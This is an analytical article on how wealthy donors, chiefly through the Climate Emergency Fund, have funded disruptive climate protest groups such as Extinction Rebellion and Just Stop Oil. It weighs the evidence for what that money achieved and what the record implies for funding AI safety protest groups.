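# Donor-funded disruptive climate protest and what it implies for funding AI protest

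## Disruptive protest and who pays for it

Disruptive protest is nonviolent action that interrupts ordinary activity, such as blocking a road or halting a sports event, whether or not it breaks the law. In 2019 a few wealthy donors began openly funding disruptive climate groups, later including Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, which both began in Britain. The main channel for their money has been the Climate Emergency Fund, a US charity that collects donations, vets protest groups and makes grants. The fund's *Case Statement*, written for donors, puts those grants at about $4 million a year. Supporters and critics still disagree about what the money achieved. Some donors who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now want to know, because AI protest groups have begun asking them for money.

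Margaret Klein Salamon, the clinical psychologist who directed the fund until March 2026, described disruptive protest to the Stanford Social Innovation Review as "intervening in some way in business as usual". Her examples are mild, such as chanting over a politician's speech. In a more disruptive protest, members of the Australian group Rising Tide paddled kayaks into Newcastle harbour in November 2025 to block one of the country's largest coal ports.

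Civil disobedience is deliberate, open and nonviolent lawbreaking for a political purpose. The philosopher John Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, gave the definition that most later writers start from, and added that protesters need not break the same law they object to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the example of suffragists who cast illegal ballots, breaking the law they opposed. A climate protester who sits down on a motorway breaks a highway law to object to an oil licence. Plenty of disruptive protest is lawful, and the difference matters to donors because US charities with 501(c)(3) tax status cannot have a substantial illegal purpose.

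A radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of its mainstream groups. Just Stop Oil was the radical flank of the British climate movement, which also includes charities that lobby and publish research. The label is relative. In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines ties it to how legitimate a group's aims, language and tactics seem to outside audiences.

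A movement's radical flank can raise or lower support for its moderates, which researchers call the radical flank effect. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) attribute the positive effect to contrast, because moderates look more reasonable beside radicals, and the negative effect to guilt by association. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand home insulation, may be a positive case. The public disliked its tactics and the group declared it had failed, yet more moderate groups working on insulation then gained ground, according to Social Change Lab research described in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, is funded by the Climate Emergency Fund, so it is not a disinterested source. The effect would have been negative if drivers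 stuck behind the blockade had come to think worse of a charity that only lobbies for insulation grants.

Haines first developed the idea by studying donations to the American civil rights movement. As Morgan (1990) explains in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Haines used outside income from individuals, churches, unions, foundations and corporations to test the popular belief that black radicals had done the movement more harm than good. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, he concluded that they provoked some backlash but helped on balance. Simpson and colleagues point out a weakness in historical records of this kind, which is that a group may turn to radical tactics because the moderates are already winning attention and support. In that case, the moderates' success causes the radicalism.

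Salience is how much attention and importance people give an issue, regardless of which side they take. If a voter who has always favoured home insulation starts to name it as one of her reasons for choosing a party, the issue has become more salient to her, but her position on it has not changed.

### What the money buys

More than half of the money that the Climate Emergency Fund grants goes to organisers' wages, often at "needs-based" rates that cover only living costs. A grant to a new group usually lets two or three activists work full time, coordinating a much larger number of volunteers. The rest pays for room hire, printing, art supplies, software, training and help with the press. Grants also cover travel, insurance and bookkeeping, and are typically $50,000 to $100,000, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. When the fund started, its founders also offered legal support,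 office space and bullhorns, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Some Climate Donors, Fed Up with “Gradualism,” Are Getting Behind Protest Movements* (2019).

A sit-down on a road costs very little. The expense is in maintaining an organisation that can recruit people, train them and bring them back the following week. The fund says it pays only for lawful parts of this work.

For many grantees, the fund covers between 50% and 95% of annual operating costs. Those percentages can overstate the donors' share of responsibility for the protests, because the accounts leave out unpaid labour and volunteers do most of the daily work in most of these groups. A grant's effect depends on what would have happened without it. Some of the volunteers would have protested on the roads anyway, though perhaps in smaller numbers and with less effective press work.

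### Why most foundations stay away

Large climate foundations have long preferred moderate green groups and insider methods, such as work with electricity companies, carbon pricing, and climate diplomacy. Inside Philanthropy noted the common criticism that these foundations focus on incremental steps and on outcomes they can measure soon. But they have reasons to be cautious about protest.

Legal risk gives a foundation one reason to hesitate over funding a group whose members intend to get arrested, even if the foundation's money only rents the training room. The Climate Emergency Fund built its appeal around this fear. It accepts anonymous gifts and tells donors that they are "fully insulated from legal risk", though this assurance has only the authority of a fundraising document.

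A donor's reputation is harder to protect. In October 2022 two Just Stop Oil activists threw soup over the glass in front of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* at the National Gallery in London. Sarah Ezzy, one of the fund's founders, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the fund had not known about the action in advance. She said that keeping its distance from grantees was useful in some ways but also led to uneven results. A donor who keeps that distance cannot steer a protest group, and may first learn from the news what the grant has helped to bring about.

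Tighter conditions might not solve this. Movements are often decentralised by choice, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Leery of Supporting Grassroots Organizing Need to Rethink How They Evaluate Such Work* presents research finding that this informality is part of what makes them effective. According to the same article, most people who run foundations come from advocacy, law or philanthropy, few have ever organised a movement, and they tend to trust strategies that rely on a small number of experts.

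The results of protest are also hard to demonstrate. A government that changes course has usually heard from lobbyists, voters, courts, companies and its own officials as well as from protesters. Even the Climate Emergency Fund, which claims a long list of victories for its grantees, concedes that thousands of connected factors contribute to each one. A programme officer who must report to a board each year will find a grant for a policy study much easier to defend than one for protest.

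Some activists are also wary of funders. *The Price of Civil Rights* examines how the conduct of the Garland Fund, the NAACP's biggest funder, might explain why the American civil rights organisation turned after 1930 from campaigning against racial violence to campaigning against segregated schools. An activist who has read that history may prefer to collect small donations from supporters.

### How little of climate philanthropy reaches protest

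The Climate Emergency Fund tells donors that only 1% of European foundation giving went to grassroots and movement building, and that only a fraction of that 1% paid for disruption. It attributes the 1% figure to the ClimateWorks Foundation, which funds climate work and tracks climate giving. The figure appears to come from *Foundation funding for climate change mitigation* (Roeyer, Desanlis and Cracknell, 2021), which sorted 6,230 grants from 2016, 2018 and 2020, worth €1.8 billion, by place and purpose.

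The 1% is a share of European foundations' climate grants, which made up less than 2% of their total giving. Within Europe, grassroots and movement building received €4.6 million in 60 grants, or 0.7% of the climate money spent there. Outside Europe, it received €13 million in only eight grants, or 1.2%. The combined amount is almost exactly 1% of all the climate money. Foundations did fund another kind of confrontation in these years, giving €22 million to legal interventions in Europe, nearly five times as much as they gave to movement building there.

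Roeyer and colleagues had to put each grant into a single category, and they warn that money for movements is hard to separate from money for other work with the public. The European share is under 4% even if the catch-all category for public engagement is included. They did not count disruptive groups separately, so there is no figure for the fund's "fraction". The data end in 2020, a year after the fund began, and the fund knows of no comparable count for the United States. The figure is good evidence that protest was a very small part of climate philanthropy at the end of the 2010s, but weaker evidence about the present.

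Whether the next dollar would do much good depends on whether protest can change policy, and by what means, so a small share does not prove that it would.

### Three routes to influence, and how each can fail

Protest funders talk most about disruption working through attention. A disruption gets into the news, the issue becomes more prominent, and politicians need a position on it. The Climate Emergency Fund compares two protests from April 2023: a peaceful Extinction Rebellion gathering called "The Big One" and a Just Stop Oil supporter's interruption of the world snooker championship. The fund reads Google search data as showing that one person's disruption can arouse as much interest as 100,000 people marching. It also reports a median of 135 media mentions for its disruptive grantees, against 8 for the others. This second comparison is rough because it sets groups from before early 2022,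 when the fund stopped supporting non-disruptive work, against groups from afterwards, and much else changed between those years, including the pandemic.

Attention helps most when the public already supports a demand that politicians have neglected. When people are undecided or hostile, more coverage may only give opponents an audience. Coverage can also focus on the stunt and overlook the rest of a campaign. Salamon complained that after the soup protest, many people asked her why Just Stop Oil had not targeted fossil fuel sites instead. Its members had blockaded such sites some months earlier, with hundreds of arrests, but the questioners had missed this, even though the purpose of the blockades was clearer.

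Disruptive protest gains bargaining power through other organisations. A minister who will not be seen giving way to people glued to a road can still reach an agreement with a charity that asks for something similar. The fund argues that insiders negotiate from a much stronger position when a movement has a disruptive wing. This requires a moderate group with a proposal ready and access to decision-makers. Disruption can also harm moderates through guilt by association, and Simpson and colleagues note that a movement's opponents may deliberately tie its moderates to its radicals. The moderates then lose their meetings with decision-makers or spend them disowning someone else's blockade. Experiments on the radical flank effect test only part of this, because they can measure how survey participants feel about a moderate group but not what a minister concedes.

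Protest can also harm its target directly. A blocked port loses shipping time, and a politician whom activists follow from event to event loses some standing. This approach doesn't depend on public sympathy, so it appeals to groups that have little. But the harm often falls on the wrong people. A motorway blockade, for example, delays commuters without reducing an oil company's income. A company may also be able to absorb the loss or obtain a court order, and a government can make protest riskier through arrests, prison sentences and new laws.

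The same action can succeed by one of these routes and fail by another. Simpson and colleagues review earlier research which found that radical tactics usually reduce support for the group that uses them, whatever their effect on moderate groups in the same movement. A donor who cares only about the policy might accept that loss if the tactics advance it. The group has more to lose, because it has to find new recruits every month.

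### Why AI safety donors look at this record

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Its advocates have mostly worked inside AI companies, government and think tanks. Transformer credits this approach with real gains, including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but describes them as fragile, since the Trump administration rescinded the order. People who believe dangerous systems may arrive within a few years see little time to rebuild such gains the same way. Climate campaigners used much the same argument to justify disruptive protest.

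They would be starting from a small base. Holly Elmore, who directs the protest group PauseAI US, has said that its demonstrations are often very small because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), written by a Social Change Lab author for NationofChange, found resistance to AI scattered among local disputes over particular harms that were not yet connected. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* appeals to donors by calling movement building "badly neglected", as the Climate Emergency Fund does for climate. PauseAI lists volunteer stipends, venues, travel and campaign materials among the things donations pay for.

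Others in the field think outside pressure would damage the work inside. Anton Leicht, a writer quoted in Transformer, fears that a popular movement would muddy the policy debate and lead people to associate serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters", which is the negative radical flank effect. Most AI protest groups have so far stayed within the law, and PauseAI forbids its members any illegal activity. Much of the climate record therefore concerns tactics these groups do not currently use, and a donor who wants to learn from it would need to separate the results of protest in general from the results of protesters' willingness to be arrested.

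## The Climate Emergency Fund

Rory Kennedy and Trevor Neilson began discussing a climate fund after California's Woolsey Fire of 2018. Kennedy is a documentary filmmaker and daughter of Robert F. Kennedy, and Neilson is an investor who advised celebrities on their giving. Both lived in Malibu, and wildfires had temporarily forced them out of their homes, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Aileen Getty and Rory Kennedy Lead New Climate Fund to Support Activists* (2019). Kennedy told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that they had found no significant social change "without people getting to the streets". They took the idea to Aileen Getty, an heiress whose family had sold Getty Oil in 1984, and she became the founding donor. The fourth founder, Sarah Ezzy, is vice-president of Getty's foundation. The founders incorporated the fund in June 2019 and announced it the next month.

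The donors among them had given for years to established groups such as the Sierra Club and had come to see them as too slow. "The era of gradualism in environmental activism is over," Neilson said in *Meet the Millionaires Helping to Pay for Climate Protests*, a New York Times article that the fund has republished. Getty sounded less certain. In *The Energy 202* (2019), a Washington Post newsletter published the week the fund launched, she said that even if the new approach failed, it was better than work "that hasn't amounted to any change".

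Sources disagree about the size of Getty's first gift. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that she committed $600,000, while The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that supporters had pledged $600,000 in total, including $500,000 from Getty. The Chronicle's version is probably right, since it dates from the launch and accounts for both figures. By October 2022, she had given $1 million of her own money, according to The Art Newspaper (2022).

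The Independent reported that Neilson hoped the fund would grow "a hundred times" within months. That would have been about $60 million, roughly ten times what the fund has raised in its best year since. According to Giving Compass, by late 2019 it had raised over $1 million and already paid out about $800,000 in 26 grants, to groups ranging from the climate campaign 350.org to Extinction Rebellion. Some grants were as small as $2,000. The founders wanted to support activists in 100 cities and towns, and they offered "activist starter kits" to young people with no organisation backing them.

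### Income and grants

The Climate Emergency Fund's income more than doubled in 2022 and has been lower since. The 2021 figures in the table come from the fund's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, and the later figures come from its *Case Statement*.

| Year | Donations received | Grants made |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.3 million | $1.3 million |
| 2022 | $6.1 million | $5.0 million |
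| 2023 | $4.8 million | $3.5 million |
| 2024 | $5.6 million | $4.3 million |
| 2025 | $4.7 million | $4.1 million |

Since 2019 the Climate Emergency Fund has granted $22.5 million to 156 organisations, about three-quarters of it from 2022 onwards. These figures are approximate. The fund's *2023 Annual Report* puts that year's grants at $3.74 million, about $200,000 more than the *Case Statement* does. Its unaudited accounts also give total assets as $2.4 million in one place and $1.44 million in another.

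Adam McKay, who directed the climate film *Don't Look Up*, pledged $4 million to the fund in September 2022 and joined its board. He later auctioned film memorabilia to raise more. *Meet the Money Behind Disruptive Climate Protests*, an April 2023 Bloomberg article by Woody, credits the pledge with helping the fund quadruple its grants between 2021 and 2022. The pledge cannot explain all of that growth, because the fund had paid for Just Stop Oil's launch months earlier. At the end of 2022 the fund was still waiting for $3 million in promised contributions, but its accounts do not name the donors.

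A pledge of that size is large for an organisation that raises about $5 million a year. The fund had almost 2,000 donors in 2023, many of them small. One of the better-known donors is Abigail Disney, an heir to the Disney fortune, who joined a blockade of private jets at an airport on Long Island and was arrested.

The fund is American, but British groups received $3.16 million of its grants in 2022, or 63% of that year's total. US groups received $1.04 million and groups elsewhere in Europe $620,000. The fund spends about $1 million a year on its own staff, fundraising and administration. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it encourages people to give directly to protest groups where they can, and presents itself as an option for donors who want a tax deduction or would rather have an intermediary choose the groups.

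### From application to final report

Groups apply through an online portal. In *Apply for a Grant*, the fund says grants typically range from $25,000 to $85,000, advises applicants to ask for less than $100,000, and promises an answer within two to six weeks. Applicants must show that they rely mainly on volunteers, could grow quickly, and include disruption in their strategy.

They must also show that a legally recognised nonprofit will receive the money. Many protest groups have no legal status, so they use a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that accepts and manages money on their behalf. In the United States, the sponsor must supply the tax authority's letter recognising its status and its agreement with the group. The fund's 2022 tax return lists what looks like an example, a $206,000 grant to a peer-support institute in Maryland with the purpose "Extinction Rebellion project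 funds".

The fund then considers how much organising experience the group's leaders have, whether their demands could win wide support, how well they get on with the rest of the movement, and whether the group has a healthy internal culture. It gives particular weight to recruitment, because it wants a successful protest to bring in people who will organise the next one. Since 2022 the board has approved grants by majority vote, and its members can vote by email.

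The process can be much shorter. In October 2021, five young activists began a hunger strike outside the White House, paying their costs with their own credit cards. The fund gave them $20,000 without being asked.

Before receiving any money, a grantee signs an agreement to remain strictly nonviolent and to spend the grant only on legal activities. It also submits a budget for the fund to approve. Permitted costs include recruitment, training, press support and organisers' wages. A grant can therefore pay someone to train a blockade team. The fund says that it does not pay for "protest itself", and people who attend a protest or take direct action do so as unpaid volunteers.

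It is less clear whether the fund's money can be used for bail, because its application guidance and FAQ do not list bail as either permitted or forbidden. The legal support the founders initially offered included money for activist groups' legal expenses and help through Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights, an advocacy group. A rule limiting funding to legal activities does not obviously exclude bail, since paying it is lawful.

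These restrictions limit how a group can spend a grant more than they limit what the group does. If the fund pays an organiser's salary, the group can spend its other donations on something the fund would refuse to cover. A group that gets nearly its whole budget from one funder has little other money to move around, but its salaried organiser may still spend the week preparing a protest that ends in arrests.

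At the end of the grant, the group reports its spending on each line of the approved budget, how many people it trained, how many attended its protests and how much press coverage it received. The fund uses results like these to grade its grantees. The share earning a B- or better rose from 40% in 2021 to 80% in both 2022 and 2023. Since the fund chooses the groups, sets the criteria and awards the grades, the improvement shows mainly that the fund got better at finding groups that met its own standards.

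The fund generally leaves strategy to its grantees, though it helps young organisers with budgeting and fundraising.

### The disruption-only rule

At first the founders defined protest broadly. Ezzy recalled that they were also looking at "moms who care about their kids' futures". Getty considered any gathering in the street nonviolent protest and said she was trying "just to activate people".

In early 2022 the fund narrowed its policy to fund only groups that use disruptive tactics or directly support groups that do. A support organisation can qualify by training people for a particular disruptive campaign, handling its press or building its digital tools. Social Change Lab is one such grantee. The fund's 2022 accounts still included a $20,000 grant for lobbying governments to declare a climate emergency, although the fund may have agreed to that grant before the new policy took effect.

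The rule coincided with a turn towards seed funding, which is money given before or just after a group starts, when it has few other sources. The fund compares this work to venture capital, in which an investor accepts that many young companies will fail in the hope that a few will become very large. In *Seed Funding for New Movements* it gives its share of the budgets of three early grantees:

| Grantee | First year | Second year |
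|---|---|---|
| A22 Network | over 90% | over 50% |
| Climate Defiance | over 90% | 50% |
| Scientist Rebellion | over 90% | over 90% |

The A22 Network is an international set of protest groups, including Just Stop Oil, that share a method for recruiting and taking action. Climate Defiance, which started in the United States in early 2023, interrupts events where politicians and officials speak. Scientist Rebellion began in 2021 and brings scientists into disruptive protests.

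The fund can more credibly claim to have made a difference where its share is this high than where it supports an established group. Extinction Rebellion UK would have existed without the fund. It gets most of its money from individuals, and its co-founder Clare Farrell told Woody that the fund's grants helped with the upfront costs of large actions. Climate Defiance might not have existed without the fund, at least as an organisation with paid staff, although another donor might have stepped in, or the founders might have started with volunteers and grown more slowly.

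Heavy early funding also leaves a group exposed if the funder withdraws. Just Stop Oil had begun raising small donations by April 2023, when the fund still provided most of its money. The fund now describes the A22 Network as financially self-reliant. Scientist Rebellion showed no decline in its dependence on the fund over its first two years.

### What the press figures measure

The fund defends the disruption-only rule with a comparison of the coverage its grantees received before and after the change.

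| Press hits | Disruptive grantees | Non-disruptive grantees |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 135 | 8 |
| Average | 905 | 66 |
| Median per $1,000 | 3.04 | 0.11 |
| Average per $1,000 | 11.36 | 0.81 |
| Median per attendee | 0.567 | 0.002 |
| Average per attendee | 5.828 | 0.148 |

The disruptive groups averaged 905 hits, almost seven times their median of 135. A small number of them must have received most of the coverage, so a donor choosing a typical group should expect something closer to the median. The fund does not say how many groups are in each column, so a reader cannot tell how much one famous grantee affects the results.

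Besides the pandemic, the two periods differ because the fund nearly quadrupled its grants in 2022, concentrated them in Britain and introduced its grading system. Dividing by dollars corrects for the larger grants but not for better selection or a more interested British press. A fairer test would compare disruptive and non-disruptive groups of similar size in the same country and year.

Dividing by attendance favours small stunts almost by definition. One person who interrupts a televised snooker match produces a very high figure, while a march of 100,000 produces a tiny one even if every newspaper reports it. The averages do not support the fund's conclusion that an individual protester achieves 39 times as much "narrative impact" by joining a disruptive protest, because a second or third person at the snooker table would add little coverage. The measure also fits poorly with the fund's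 aim of building a mass movement.

Just Stop Oil provides a closer comparison, since it tried different targets within about a year. Its spokesperson Mel Carrington told Woody that the group got "no press coverage whatsoever" when it disrupted fossil fuel infrastructure for days, but that jumping on a snooker table was front-page news. Her account supports the idea that tactics determine coverage, though it comes from an interested party and is surely exaggerated. It also complicates the case for the rule, because blockading an oil terminal is disruptive too. If Carrington is right, disruption alone did not attract the press, and the group got coverage by choosing a target that people were already watching.

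The fund uses media coverage to track what it calls "passive support" for its grantees. But even an accurate count of press hits would not measure support, because a hostile column about a ruined sports event and a sympathetic interview about oil licences both count as hits. Reed Kurtz, a political scientist at Purdue University who studies radical climate action, told Woody that groups such as Just Stop Oil overestimate the symbolic value of museum protests and underestimate the value of targeting fossil fuel infrastructure. Salamon replied that the press does not cover protests at such sites.

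The totals are also hard to reconcile. The fund counted about 25,000 media mentions for all its grantees in 2022 and 44,000 in 2023. It also credits Just Stop Oil alone with over 100,000 press hits between 2022 and 2024. Even if Just Stop Oil had received every mention in the first two years, it would have needed at least 31,000 more in 2024. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the fund counted differently in different documents.

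Philip Eubanks, then the fund's deputy director, gave the Stanford Social Innovation Review a much larger estimate of $4 billion in advertising value for the coverage, against an investment of $12.8 million. That investment matches the fund's grants for 2022 to 2024. By his estimate, each dollar bought more than $300 of publicity.

An advertising value is an estimate of what it would cost to buy the same amount of space or airtime. It is a poor guide to what protest coverage is worth, because protesters do not control the message as advertisers do. A report in which commuters complain about a blockade could have a high advertising value without helping the group. The $4 billion figure also does not represent money saved, because no climate campaign was going to spend that much on advertising.

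The ratio also credits the fund's grants with too much. It leaves out the fund's running costs, the grantees' other income and the work of their volunteers. If it includes all coverage of groups such as Extinction Rebellion, which get most of their money from other donors, the fund is claiming credit for publicity that others largely paid for. More than $2.5 billion of the value came from 2024, when the fund made only a third of the grants, and the fund has not published a method that would explain the difference.

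A more modest claim may be more useful. The fund uses Meltwater, a media-monitoring service, and Salamon said the fund's grantees account for 5% of all climate coverage. If that is roughly right, a few dozen small organisations have attracted a lot of attention for their size, though the figure would not show what readers thought of them.

### How the founders parted from the fund

In October 2022, eight days after the soup protest at the National Gallery, Aileen Getty defended it in a Guardian article, *I fund climate activism* (Getty, 2022). She wrote that her first reaction had been shock but that she was proud of the conversation the activists had started. She called disruptive activism "the fastest route to transformative change". The publicity had drawn attention to her background, and critics pointed out that an oil heiress was paying for protests against oil. Getty had expected this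 criticism since the fund's launch, when she said she knew that "the optics are what they are".

She also stressed that she gave to the fund, which chose the groups, and that she had no direct control over their actions. She described the grantees' work as "nonviolent legal civil disobedience". Civil disobedience means breaking the law, so the phrase makes sense only if "legal" refers to the activities that the grants pay for.

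Getty and Ezzy left the board in 2023. Getty later told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that when the fund began to focus on particular kinds of activism, "it just didn't align with my values". The magazine infers that this contributed to both departures. Her explanation doesn't fully account for the timing. The fund had adopted the disruption-only rule in early 2022, and she was still publicly defending its most controversial grantee that October. She may have changed her mind over the following months, or she may have already had doubts but felt obliged to stand by young activists under attack.

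Rose Abramoff, a climate scientist who had been arrested seven times at protests, some of them with groups the fund supported, succeeded Ezzy as president of the board. The change brought the board closer to the activists, but the fund kept ties to its founders. Its list of supporters for 2023 includes Ezzy and the Aileen Getty Foundation, and Kennedy was still treasurer that year and praised the grantees in public. By spring 2026 none of the four founders was on the board.

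Neilson had stepped down earlier, and his criticism was harsher. In June 2023 he called Just Stop Oil's slow marches through London "performative" and the protests "counterproductive" (Cutler, 2023, *Just Stop Oil donor admits tactics are FAILING and 'counterproductive'*, GB News). He made a similar argument on a Sunday Times podcast, *Trevor Neilson*, where he discussed how he had helped finance Extinction Rebellion and why he thought the movement had gone wrong.

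The word "donor" in the GB News headline overstates Neilson's connection to Just Stop Oil. The group started in 2022 with the fund's money, and the fund's tax return for that year does not list him as a director. His views are a judgement about tactics, and he gave no evidence that the marches had reduced support for climate policy. They are still notable because in 2019 he had wanted people "screaming loudly" in the streets. The marches were also among the group's milder tactics, and Carrington had described them two months earlier as entirely legal.

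### A new director and an incubator

Salamon became chair of the board in March 2026, and Eubanks succeeded her as executive director. Eubanks has spent most of his career raising money, including five years at the Committee to Protect Journalists, which defends press freedom.

The fund's largest initiative is now the Climate Resistance Incubator, which will select small teams of activists and coach them before and during long campaigns. Its mentors include Varshini Prakash, who co-founded the American youth climate group Sunrise Movement, and Paul Engler and Carlos Saavedra, who co-founded the training organisation Momentum. Salamon pointed out that Sunrise spent a year preparing with Momentum's help before it launched. She wants new groups to have the same chance to learn from experienced organisers.

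This could address a weakness in the fund's earlier approach, which depended on promising groups forming on their own and applying for money. It also reduces the distance that Getty relied on when she defended the soup protest. A funder that selects a team, provides its mentors and helps plan its campaign will find it harder to disclaim responsibility for what the team does.

Eubanks hopes to launch several groups and believes that $20 million a year could help build a worldwide movement. The *Case Statement* estimates that $12 million a year would fully support disruptive climate protest. In 2025 donors gave the fund $4.7 million.

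## Extinction Rebellion in Britain and the Netherlands

Extinction Rebellion's most influential protest took place before the Climate Emergency Fund existed. The group launched in London in October 2018. It demanded that the government declare a climate emergency, cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2025, and follow the decisions of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected members of the public study an issue and recommend policy. A country reaches net zero when it removes as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it emits.

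On 15 April 2019 Extinction Rebellion supporters occupied several places in central London, and held some for more than a week. They blocked Waterloo Bridge and Oxford Circus, staged a "die-in" at the Natural History Museum, and glued themselves to trains and to the home of Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour leader, according to ITV News' *Extinction Rebellion protests cost police extra £7m, Met boss says* (2019). Many stayed until officers carried them away, because the organisers believed that getting large numbers of supporters arrested would attract attention and stretch the police. AOL's *XR protests cost police more than twice as much as violent crime* (2019) gives 1,148 arrests for April.

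The Metropolitan Police first put its extra costs, including overtime and equipment, at just over £7 million. It later calculated a total of £16 million (Thompson, 2019, *£37 million cost of Extinction Rebellion protests a ‘horrendous strain’*). The difference is probably the normal pay of officers moved from other duties. When Extinction Rebellion returned to London in April 2022, diverting officers accounted for £7.4 million of the £10.1 million police bill, according to Big Issue. Much of the public cost of such a protest is therefore other police work that goes undone.

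### What the April protest changed in Britain

Within ten weeks of the occupations, the House of Commons had declared a climate emergency and a net zero target had become law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2018 | Ministers ask the Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, for advice on a net zero target |
| 31 October 2018 | Extinction Rebellion launches |
| 15–25 April 2019 | London occupations |
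| 1 May 2019 | The Commons approves a Labour motion declaring an environment and climate emergency |
| 2 May 2019 | The Climate Change Committee recommends net zero by 2050 |
| 20 June 2019 | Six Commons committees announce a citizens' assembly on climate |
| 27 June 2019 | The 2050 net zero target becomes law |
| January–May 2020 | The citizens' assembly meets |

The protest most plausibly sped up the emergency declaration. Labour brought its motion days after the occupations ended, and the motion closely matched the group's first demand. The Stanford Social Innovation Review credits Extinction Rebellion with pressuring Parliament into it, but there were other pressures. School pupils had been striking for months, the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg had spoken to MPs during the occupations, and local councils had been declaring emergencies since the previous autumn. Parliament also conceded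 little, since the motion passed without a formal vote and did not oblige the government to do anything.

The net zero law had much more force, but the evidence that the protest caused it is weaker. Ministers responded to a UN scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C by asking the committee for advice, two weeks before Extinction Rebellion launched. The committee would almost certainly have recommended a 2050 target even if nobody had blocked Waterloo Bridge. The law replaced an existing target of an 80% emissions cut by 2050, and its deadline was 25 years later than the protesters wanted.

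The protest may have affected how quickly ministers accepted the advice. They introduced the legislation about six weeks after receiving it, when polls showed growing concern about the environment. But Theresa May was about to step down as prime minister and wanted a legacy, which could explain the speed equally well.

The citizens' assembly is an intermediate case. Extinction Rebellion had made the idea prominent, and the committees adopted it soon after the protest. But Parliament had already tried the format in 2018 to consider how to fund social care. The group had demanded an assembly whose decisions the government would follow, but the climate assembly could only advise.

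Extinction Rebellion held a larger, two-week protest in October 2019. The police made 1,828 arrests, over 50% more than in April, and had charged 164 people by 22 October. Policing cost £21 million, including £11.8 million in staffing and almost £6 million for officers from 38 other forces. Cressida Dick, the head of the Metropolitan Police, said that the rest of London had received a worse service and that some investigations would never happen.

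No policy change comparable to those of the spring followed the October protests. The April protests had begun just before an official report gave ministers a proposal they could accept. In October there was no such proposal, and Brexit was taking up most of Parliament's time. If that explains the difference, the number of arrests mattered less than whether the government already had a proposal to consider.

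### Who paid for Extinction Rebellion

The Climate Emergency Fund made its grants too late to pay for the April occupations. Extinction Rebellion's success attracted the fund's money, and several of the group's chapters were among the fund's first grantees. Sarah Ezzy told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that she and Aileen Getty had reservations about some of the group's actions but were impressed by its results in Parliament.

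Individuals provide most of the British group's money. The best known is Christopher Hohn, a billionaire hedge fund manager, who confirmed in October 2019 that he had recently given £50,000. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a charity he co-founded, had given more than £150,000, according to the Jersey Evening Post. TFN's *Extinction Rebellion on road to becoming millionaires* says only that the charity "is thought" to have made its gift, and names the rock band Radiohead as another major donor.

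City AM's *Chris Hohn* later described Hohn as the group's largest single donor. The two gifts total about £200,000, a large sum for a volunteer movement but a small one for Hohn, whose firm paid him £575 million in 2022. The gifts also show that a rich donor could support the group without an intermediary, although Hohn's name then appeared in the news during a week of mass arrests.

The Climate Emergency Fund's *Fighting fossil fuels* lists Extinction Rebellion Netherlands as a past beneficiary for a 2022 campaign against fossil fuel subsidies, but does not give the size of the grant. Without that figure and the group's total budget, a donor cannot tell how much the campaign depended on the fund.

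### The train at Canning Town

During the morning rush hour on 17 October 2019, near the end of the second London protest, activists climbed onto the roof of an Underground train at Canning Town station in east London. Commuters who could not get to work dragged a protester down and attacked him. Footage of the incident dominated coverage of the protest that day.

The target contradicted the activists' message, because they wanted people to use less fossil fuel but had stopped an electric train that keeps commuters out of cars. Many of the passengers had little influence over climate policy and stood to lose pay by arriving late. A week earlier, hundreds of protesters had blocked the main entrance to London City Airport, and some had climbed onto the terminal roof. That protest also disrupted travellers' plans, but the airport's connection to emissions was obvious.

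Many of the group's supporters had foreseen the problem. In an internal poll, most respondents opposed disrupting the Underground, no matter how it was done. A small team went ahead anyway. Extinction Rebellion allowed any group that accepted its principles to act in its name, and nobody at the centre could forbid it. After the attack, the organisation acknowledged that the action had caused division.

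Decentralisation makes donor control a more serious problem. A funder that keeps its distance from a protest group can hope that the group's leaders will exercise judgement. At Canning Town the members' judgement was sound, but the organisation could not enforce it. A donor considering a decentralised group would learn more by asking who can stop a bad action than by reading the group's strategy.

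### Giving up disruption in 2023

In January 2023 Extinction Rebellion UK announced it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its primary tactic. It said emissions were still rising after four years of protest, and that it would now prioritize attendance over arrests. It hoped to bring in people who agreed with its aims but would never sit in a road. By then newer groups had taken over blocking traffic, and the government was increasing the penalties for it.

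The first test was "The Big One", a four-day gathering around Parliament from 21 April. Around two dozen other groups supported it, and their demands included an end to fossil fuel development. Extinction Rebellion co-founder Clare Farrell told Woody that she saw more mainstream environmentalists who were ready to "get off their sofa" but not to glue themselves to a motorway.

Extinction Rebellion had aimed for 100,000 people, and the Climate Emergency Fund gives that number as the attendance. Woody, who covered the event at the time, wrote only of "thousands". Organisers' totals for a multi-day event can also count the same person more than once. The gathering was large, but 100,000 is best treated as an upper estimate.

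The Big One achieved little with the government. The organisers gave ministers until the final afternoon to open talks on their demands, and ministers did not respond. The event also attracted less attention than its size might suggest, though the fund's comparison with Just Stop Oil's snooker protest a few days earlier exaggerates the contrast. The fund compared British searches for "Extinction Rebellion" and "Just Stop Oil" during April 2023. The count leaves out searches for "The Big One", and Just Stop Oil's figures could include interest in the slow marches it began that same week.

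The gathering did show that Extinction Rebellion could organise a large lawful event and that other organisations would endorse it. Those alliances could help a later campaign, but counts of searches or press mentions do not measure them. Woody describes the event as part of a "Spring Uprising" that the fund was financing a year after it adopted its disruption-only rule. The fund apparently did not see a temporary change of tactics as a reason to withdraw.

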